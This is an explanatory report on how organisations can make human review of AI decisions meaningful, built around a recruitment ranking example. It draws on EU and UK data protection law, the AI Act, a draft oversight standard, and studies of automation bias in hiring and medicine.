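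3. *Interpret the output correctly.* Place 2,000 is a position among this month's applicants, not a grade, and places 500 and 900 may differ by a single point. The recruiter needs to see the score, the cut-off and the reasons for the score. Software that counts matching keywords can list them. A ranker that compares lists of numbers or asks a language model has no such list, so any reasons it displays may be plausible without being the real ones. A confidence score would not help here either, because the package can be sure of its match and still have the wrong date.
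4. *Disregard, override or reverse the output.* To disregard the rank, the recruiter judges the application from the CV alone. To override it, she moves the applicant from the rejections to the interviews. To reverse it, she withdraws a rejection that has already gone out. The screen needs a control for each, and using it should take no more effort than agreeing. If confirming takes one click and overriding takes a form with five fields, a busy recruiter will confirm.
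5. *Stop the system.* In the wording of the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, the system must come to "a halt in a safe state". For the package, this means that no rejections go out, any two-day countdown to a rejection stops, and new applications wait unranked. If the stop button halts the ranking but not the e-mail module, yesterday's wrong rejections still go out.

The recruiter learns most of what the first of the five steps requires before she starts reviewing, and she will rarely need the last. She therefore spends nearly all her time on each application reading the file, interpreting the rank and deciding.

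A well-designed review screen is not enough if the organisation discourages staff from overriding the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

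### Five ways to organise the review

The firm also has to decide which files the recruiters open and what they know when they open them.

| Arrangement | Cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | Some time for every file, so little for each | Obvious faults in any file | Faults that take longer to see; patterns across files |
| Review exceptions | Low, if there are few exceptions | Unreadable or unusual files | Mistakes that look normal to the software |
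| Review a random sample | Whatever the firm chooses | Recurring faults, and roughly how common they are | Rare faults; single mistakes outside the sample |
| Judge before seeing the output | A full reading and a written verdict for each file | Rankings that look plausible but are wrong | The recruiter's own errors; files nobody selected |
| Have two people verify | At least double the time per file | One person's slip or prejudice | Mistakes that both share, such as trust in the same misread date |

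Exception review depends on *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Gaube and colleagues describe handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Its weakness is that the system often has to recognise those limits itself. The EDPS warns that even software that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way to pass the case to a person. The package registered no uncertainty about the date, so it would not have flagged the applicant.

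The firm can reduce this problem by writing some of the rules itself. For example, it could send a recruiter every rejected file in which the package found less than a year of experience in a CV of two pages or more. That rule would have flagged the applicant's file, but a random sample can also turn up faults that nobody thought to write a rule for.

The EDPS objects to sampling because reviewers look at decisions after they have taken effect, and because people outside the sample get no protection from mistakes. The firm can largely answer the first objection by holding all rejection letters until the recruiters have read the sample. Baum and Laux do not count a review as after the fact if a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Holding the letters also partly answers the second objection. If a recruiter finds a misread date in the sample, the firm can search all 1,800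 files for the same fault and rank the affected applicants again before anyone hears back. However, applicants would wait longer for an answer, and a one-off mistake outside the sample would still go unnoticed.

A recruiter can't judge applications independently if the firm hides the rank but gives her only rejected files, because she already knows the package's decision. The pile has to include accepted applications too, in a proportion that doesn't let her guess which are which. She then records her verdict before she sees the rank. The EDPS suggests this order for work that is not urgent, partly because it shows how often people change their minds once they see the output.

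Two recruiters can check a file in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the second reviews the first one's decision, which is quicker, but seeing that decision may influence her. In parallel, neither knows the other's answer, and the firm needs a rule for disagreements. The AI Act requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5) (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy), at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further and proposes independent review by more than one person for any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Reviewing the firm's rejections this way would take 240 hours a month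 at four minutes a reading, or one and a half full-time jobs.

### What forty hours a month can buy

If each of the two overseers spends one hour a day on individual files, they have 40 hours over 20 working days, or one minute for each of the 2,400 applications. The table shows what else they could do with those hours.

| Use of the 40 hours | Files read | Time per file | Rejections nobody reads |
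|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 2,400 | 1 minute | 0 |
| All rejections | 1,800 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 0 |
| A third of the rejections | 600 | 4 minutes | 1,200 |
| Verdict before rank, on a mixed pile with three rejections to each acceptance | 480 | 5 minutes | 1,440 |
| Two recruiters on each rejection | 300 | 4 minutes each | 1,500 |

One minute is enough to notice a blank file or an application for the wrong job, but hardly enough to compare a two-page CV with the extracted data. Recruiters can make that comparison in four minutes, but then they have time for only 600 rejections. If they review the applicants ranked 601 to 1,200, they will find people who only just missed the cut, but will never see the applicant ranked 2,000. She would have a one in three chance of being reviewed if they chose at random.

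A simple formula helps to compare a quick look at everything with a careful look at a part. Let *E* be the number of wrong rejections in a month, *t* the minutes spent on each file and *p*(*t*) the probability that a recruiter recognises a wrong rejection in that time. The recruiters can read 2,400/*t* of the 1,800 rejections. If they choose them at random and *t* is at least 80 seconds, they can expect to catch

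*E* × (4/3) × *p*(*t*) / *t*

If 36 rejections are wrong and each recruiter recognises 60% of those she reads for four minutes, the pair would catch about seven a month by reading separate files. Reading all the rejections for 80 seconds each would catch more only if they recognised over 20% of the wrong ones at that speed. If both recruiters read each file and their misses were independent, they would together recognise 84% of the wrong rejections they read, but they would read half as many files and catch only about five. Double review therefore makes sense for a few decisions in which any mistake would be very serious, but not for searching a large pile.

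The 60% is invented. In experiments, how often reviewers notice a system's mistakes varies widely by task, so the firm would have to measure its own rate.

Combining flagging with random sampling makes better use of the hours. If the firm's own rules flag 200 suspicious rejections, reading them takes 800 minutes. The remaining 1,600 minutes are enough to read 400 of the other 1,600, chosen at random. An applicant with a two-page CV whom the system listed as having no experience would certainly be checked, and everyone else who was rejected would have a one in four chance. Still, 1,200 people would receive a rejection that nobody had checked.

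The budget is also optimistic. It leaves the second overseer no time for her main task, watching for changes in the pattern. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during oversight, so time when the recruiter is also answering the phone does not count as review. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a sharp rise in the use of AI in recruitment by both employers and applicants. If AI helps people apply for more jobs and the firm receives 3,600 applications a month, the time available for each falls from one minute to 40 seconds.

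### When review counts under data protection law

Concentrating on a subset may catch more mistakes, but it creates a legal problem. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and a recital gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The 1,200 rejections that nobody reads are probably such decisions, however carefully the recruiters read the other 600. If the recruiters approve all 1,800, a person takes part in each decision, but it is doubtful whether 80 seconds is enough to count as human intervention.

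The law sets no minimum time for a review. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says reviewers must be able to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm ignored. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dental appointment that day. If reviewers cannot make such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated.

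By that standard, a recruiter who sees only the package's one-page summary cannot carry out a meaningful review, even if she spends ten minutes on it. She needs the CV and the covering letter, and sometimes has to ask the applicant a question. The Dutch authority adds that the freedom to seek more information has limits, because collecting more personal data can itself intrude on people. It also notes that an interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership may abandon her own view when an algorithm has given the candidate a nine, since a number is easier to defend than an impression.

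Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the Dutch authority's final guidance to 23 July 2025. The guidance keeps the requirement to look beyond the algorithm's inputs. Following it does not guarantee compliance, and authorities in other countries need not adopt it.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself count as the automated decision if the person who signs draws strongly on it, which makes a final signature even less reliable as a defence. The EU's Court of Justice did not set a percentage of agreement above which this happens, and a high rate is ambiguous anyway, because careful recruiters will usually agree with a good ranker. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it operated autonomously where people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation,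 but following its advice is a sensible precaution for the firm.

Software may select people for a closer look without deciding anything about them. In October 2024 the Dutch authority advised on selection tools at the tax, benefits and customs services. According to an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the authority accepted the use of such tools without a specific legal basis if they lead only to enquiries, any consequences follow meaningful human review, and further conditions are met. The firm's package would be similar if it picked 600 applications to read first and left the others open, but the applicants it does not pick lose their chance of the job.

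Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The EU's data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need automation to draw up a shortlist. The firm, with 2,400 applications a month, would find it hard to argue that it needs automation too. Consent is also doubtful when applicants fear they won't be hired if they refuse. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, applicants can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

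The test in Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the contract exception so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. This would make the exception easier to use, but a token human review would still not count as meaningful.

The United Kingdom changed its own version in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A ranking package profiles every applicant, so a British employer would need good evidence of what its recruiters added. But failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU, because British law now generally allows solely automated decisions if the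 organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, which many CVs contain.

For applicants in the EU, the firm's safest course is to pay for more hours of review. Four minutes for each of the 1,800 rejections takes 120 hours a month, 80 more than the two recruiters have, or about half a full-time job. No authority has approved four minutes as sufficient, but in that time a recruiter can at least read the CV and disagree with the ranking. If she has to disagree often, the system itself is a problem. The EDPS checklist advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, because people should not have to make up for bad design.

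### Human review of AI-written texts

Human review has a different legal effect under Article 50(4), which has applied since August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception does not cover deepfakes, so a realistic AI-made video of the firm's chief executive needs a label even if a person has reviewed it.

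Suppose the firm's communications officer asks the office assistant to write an article for the website about the safety of a product. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly to include consumer safety, public health and the environment. It excludes internal messages, advice to a single client and ordinary advertising without claims about such matters. The article is therefore likely to need a label or a proper review.

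In the guidelines, *human review* means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. The review must include fact-checking. *Editorial control* means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and actually uses that power. The Commission accepts an AI-generated sustainability report that compliance staff have reviewed, and an AI translation of a human-written article if a person has reviewed the translation. It does not accept spell-checking, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, review by another AI system or cursory approval.

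The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If the officer checks the article, signs it off and then asks the assistant to shorten it, she has to check the new version or label it.

*Editorial responsibility* means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the firm itself can hold it. The Commission also wants the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or function to be public and easy to find, for instance in the website's legal notice.

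The guidelines are not binding. In July the European Commission approved only their content. Its cover note, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), postponed their application until they were formally adopted in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers translations.

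About 190 organisations have signed the voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). The Commission expects non-signatories to explain their own methods, for example by comparing them with the code. A non-signatory firm could do this with a short record of who checked each article, which facts they checked and which version they approved.

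The Commission wrote these definitions for published text, so they do not determine what counts as review of a job application. They are still the clearest official description of the difference between reading something and approving it. A recruiter who confirms a rejection without opening the file would not meet their standard for review.

### The draft European standard on human oversight

The European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-3, for providers to use when designing oversight into their systems. The Serbian standards institute listed it in March 2026 as "Transparency and human oversight" (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), but the title has since narrowed to "Human oversight". The German standards body published the draft on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

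The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. According to DIN's table of contents, it also covers the time available to react, overload of the people in charge, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and tests for automation bias. Tests would go further than Article 14, which requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias.

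StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* explains that the text is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The text would not set how many minutes the firm's recruiters must spend on a file. However, it has a part on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the risk that may remain. That could make it harder for a provider to sell a poor screening tool and leave the rest to the customer's recruiters.

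The final version of prEN 18229-3 may come quickly. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. If they use this measure for prEN 18229-3, the first edition may contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out. Even after publication, providers would not gain a legal presumption that they comply with Article 14 until the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the firm can use the draft's topics as questions for its supplier, starting with whether the supplier has ever tested real recruiters by showing them wrong rankings on its screen.

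## How often human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

A recruiter who checks the package's rejections can miss a wrong one or object to a right one. Psychologists have long used *signal detection theory* to analyse tasks like this, such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. The theory explains both kinds of error by the reviewer's *sensitivity*, which is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her *threshold*, which is how much doubt she needs before she objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

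### Why rare mistakes get through

Let *H* be the share of wrong rejections that the recruiter objects to, and *F* the share of right ones that she objects to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, *d′*, and threshold, *c*:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A recruiter who guesses has a *d′* of 0. One with a *d′* of 2 is fairly good, since at a neutral threshold she judges 84% of each kind of file correctly. Suppose she reads all 1,800 of the firm's monthly rejections, 36 of which are wrong.

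| When she objects | *c* | Wrong rejections caught, of 36 | Right rejections questioned, of 1,764 | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a mild doubt | 0 | 30 | 280 | 286 |
| At a serious doubt | 1 | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Only when nearly certain | 2 | 6 | 2 | 32 |

She is equally able to spot mistakes in every row, but she catches 30 wrong rejections in the first row and 6 in the last. The last row also has the fewest total errors, so a manager who scored her by the share of files she judged correctly would reward the habit that leaves 30 of the 36 wrong rejections in place.

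Such a high threshold need not come from laziness. The best threshold depends on how common mistakes are. The recruiter should object if what she sees in a file would be at least *β* times as likely in a wrong rejection as in a right one, where

*β* = (right rejections ÷ wrong rejections) × (stakes of a right rejection ÷ stakes of a wrong one)

The stakes for a kind of file are how much it matters whether the recruiter judges it correctly. With 36 wrong rejections in 1,800, the first factor is 49. If the stakes are equal, her best threshold is close to the last row of the table, and she catches about 6 of the 36, or 17%. If 180 rejections were wrong, the factor would be 9 and the same recruiter would catch 46%. So when the provider improves the ranker, each remaining mistake becomes more likely to get through. The firm can counteract this by changing the stakes. If it treats a missed wrong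 rejection as ten times as bad as a needless objection, she catches about 21 of the 36 at her best threshold, but also makes 64 needless objections.

Reviewers on the job learn that the software is usually right. Most experiments plant far more mistakes than a good system makes, so participants have more reason to doubt the software than a recruiter does at work.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show why a reviewer's performance changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' recommendations, points out that an overseer's score can change because it has become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because it has become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly notes that people can make different patterns of errors with two designs of an AI tool even when their overall performance is equal.

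### Two experiments with biased hiring advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the firm's situation. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Members of the public, playing the applicants, had already spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw the gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score of twelve pairs of applicants, and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen had completed more sums or repaid more.

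About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair system did not, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women and Italians. Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the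 professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias.

These professionals often disagreed with the system's recommendations, but not with the ones they should have rejected. A firm that treats a high override rate as proof of good oversight could therefore be wrong, because some overrides may only reflect the recruiter's own preferences. In the experiment, those preferences influenced decisions about equally with and without AI.

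The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The effect sizes are a poor guide to real hiring, because the "job" was mental arithmetic, the stakes were a few euros and the system was a small statistical model. But the participants were working professionals, who are often missing from laboratory studies.

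Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), found much closer agreement with the software. They analysed the choices of 528 of the American adults they recruited through an online panel. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five CVs for an interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two with the names of White men and two with the names of Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth applicant was unqualified, so picking him showed that a participant was not paying attention. Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations of varying bias.

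For well-paid jobs, the results were as follows.

| Recommendations | Chance of picking mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

When the hiring software was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices considerably when the software recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in recruitment made no detectable difference.

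The four good candidates were about equal, so no individual choice was clearly wrong, and a recommendation could serve as a tie-breaker. The 90% figure shows how easily reviewers accept a biased recommendation when nothing in the single file contradicts it, and a biased ranker would often produce such files. It does not show that recruiters would reject a plainly better applicant nine times out of ten. The researchers took the moderate bias from tests of three real language models but invented the severe one. They also discarded about a third of the scenarios, partly because of an error in how they had generated recommendations. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told the University of Washington (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get, which explains why the study used a simulation, but its results remain untested in a recruitment office.

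### Wrong advice in medicine

Mistakes are easier to identify in medicine than in hiring, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis can settle who was right. In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists dropped from 81% to 25%, and very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

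The study used no real AI system, no patient depended on the readings, and 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use. Its figures therefore cannot predict how radiologists work with a current product. But radiologists would not necessarily catch a larger share of errors if the system made fewer, because people also need more evidence to judge a suggestion wrong when errors are rare.

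A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the software had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and contained unusually many errors. Similarly, a recruiter using the recruitment package may take the absence of a warning beside a CV as a sign that the software read it correctly.

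People also follow bad advice from other people. Incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

Other experiments had similar results but give no common rate. Bauer cites a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments on scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't measure how many of the system's mistakes the clinicians caught. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

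*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a real-world trial, found no sign that physicians adopted the assessments of a chatbot that had prepared their consultations. A classifier could barely do better than chance at telling their clinical notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice, where physicians see the patient themselves, but the trial did not measure how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

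### A trial in which dividing the work succeeded

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

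With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results, which cover the cancers that screening had missed. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 of these *interval cancers* per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

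Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the interval cancer result as a 12% fall. The uncertainty range runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It showed that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, the margin the researchers had set beforehand. The evidence for a higher detection rate is stronger. It is still unknown whether AI support reduces deaths or leads to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

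The radiologists in MASAI read every mammogram themselves, and the software's score determined how many radiologists read each one, whereas the firm's recruiters approved or vetoed a finished decision. A marked spot on an image is also quick to check. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI helps more with such tasks than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes nearly as much reasoning as finding one. The trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

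The firm could apply the same principle by having one recruiter read every application and a second read those the package is most likely to get wrong. With 40 hours a month for 2,400 applications, or one minute each, it would need more staff to do this properly. A harder problem is testing the package's risk score. Missed cancers usually become apparent within a few years, which makes the score in MASAI much easier to test, but the firm never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

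### Whether reviewers lose their skill

An overseer needs to be able to do the task without the system in case she has to suspend it. A study published in 2025 suggests that this ability can decline quickly. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths, counting only examinations done without it. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

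The researchers told The Hospitalist that every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. Other causes remain possible because the researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, and the two groups of patients may have differed. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

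A Norwegian trial was designed to test whether using detection software improves or erodes endoscopists' own skill, and it found neither effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

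| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's rise with AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before.

The two studies partly conflict. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding a growth after AI exposure were 0.69 times those before. For experienced endoscopists in Norway the figure was 0.93, with an uncertainty range of 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate. But the two teams counted different growths, and the Norwegian software had not improved the experienced group's detection, so these doctors may never have depended on it. The Norwegian trial has the better design because it planned its comparison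 in advance and followed the same people for longer. However, it had few endoscopists, and some inexperienced ones performed only about two dozen examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Learning with AI from the start could even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with such software later performed better on quality measures than those taught conventionally, though this retrospective study covered only six endoscopists. None of this research involved recruiters, whose skill is harder to score. The firm would be sensible to keep its overseers reading some applications without the package.

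### People and AI together, compared with either alone

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that required creating something. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

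The pooled results undermine the common assumption that a human reviewer automatically makes an accurate system more accurate. They do not support the inference in *Humanwashing* that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because they compare each human-AI combination with whichever partner does better alone. A combination can improve every year and still fall further behind an AI that improves faster. A firm that replaces unaided recruiters with recruiters who use AI could gain even if the AI alone would have scored higher.

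A trial with the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Fifty American physicians worked through written cases, half with access to GPT-4 and half with conventional resources only. In Sánchez's summary, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested these explanations. A later trial of GPT-4 in patient-care tasks did find a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026).

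GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models are much more capable, so the gap between the model and the physician may have grown. Catching the model's mistakes has probably not become easier for physicians, since the remaining mistakes are rarer and may be harder to recognise.

### What helps reviewers

Organisations try training first, but there is little evidence that it works. In one randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy received advice from a language model on six cases. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. The course therefore did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

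Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested a much shorter exercise, in which some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test is a sorting task that measures unconscious associations between race and status. Participants' choices appeared to become less stereotyped, by up to 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. This evidence is too weak to justify an employer buying such tests, though it suggests an idea for a larger trial.

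Explanations of a system's output also have a mixed record. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, including a minus next to "female", but they still followed the biased system as readily as the fair one. Every AI grade came with such an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done worse without it. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone separate right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation is most likely to help a recruiter if she can easily check it against the applicant's file.

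Keeping the human judgement independent has better support. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and decides whether to accept it, with one that collects the two judgements separately and combines them. The second was more accurate. Advice helps only if the person can tell good advice from bad, which people in the other experiments found difficult. With independent judgements, the person does not have to assess the AI's advice, and a disagreement is informative because neither judgement has influenced the other.

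This is a reason for the firm to have recruiters record a verdict before they see the rank. A second recruiter could then decide the cases where the verdict and the rank conflict, although this would not correct a bias shared by the first recruiter and the package.

Whether accountability helps depends on what people have to answer for. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an unreliable automated aid. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The aid was simple and the participants were not pilots, so the result is at most a hint about recruiters who work with modern AI. It is consistent with the interviews in the Joint Research Centre's study, whose participants put their employer's interests first. If an employer judges recruiters mainly on how quickly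 they fill vacancies, accountability may increase their automation bias.

Displaying the system's uncertainty is also a popular proposal. Sánchez favours it over explanations written after the fact, but none of the nine main studies he appraises tested it as a separate remedy. MASAI used a related idea: the software's risk score determined which examinations got a second reader, so the benefit did not depend only on a radiologist interpreting a number correctly. Recruitment software could likewise use a score to route applications, provided that the score identifies the files the software is likely to misjudge.

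### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, the reviewer only helps officials justify algorithms that they would otherwise have to reject. Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

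Wilson and colleagues add that the word "loop" misleads people. In a real control loop, such as an operator steering a remote vehicle, sensors report the effect of each action and the operator corrects the next one. Most AI decision systems don't provide this feedback. A recruiter who confirms a rejection learns nothing about how the applicant would have performed, so she cannot improve with practice as the operator can. They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

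Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues write that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They conclude that organisations should design oversight better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, lists four things an overseer needs: enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, control over her own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish degrees of success. An overseer can take over when the system fails or, better, detect its errors. At best, the person and the system achieve *synergy*, which means that together they outperform either alone.

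The American hiring experiment fits this reply well. Its participants could choose whomever they liked but lacked information, because they saw only five candidates at a time and nobody told them that the recommendations might be biased. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is harder to explain this way. Its professionals knew about the bias, saw it itemised on the screen and were free to ignore it, and the outcomes still shifted towards discrimination. A defender could answer that they had no feedback and no guidance on when to override the system. That may be right, but nobody has shown that adding both would have been enough.

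Evidence from hospitals also supports Green's argument. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians remained responsible for every patient, but they saw one alert at a time, so even careful review would not have shown them how often the model was wrong.

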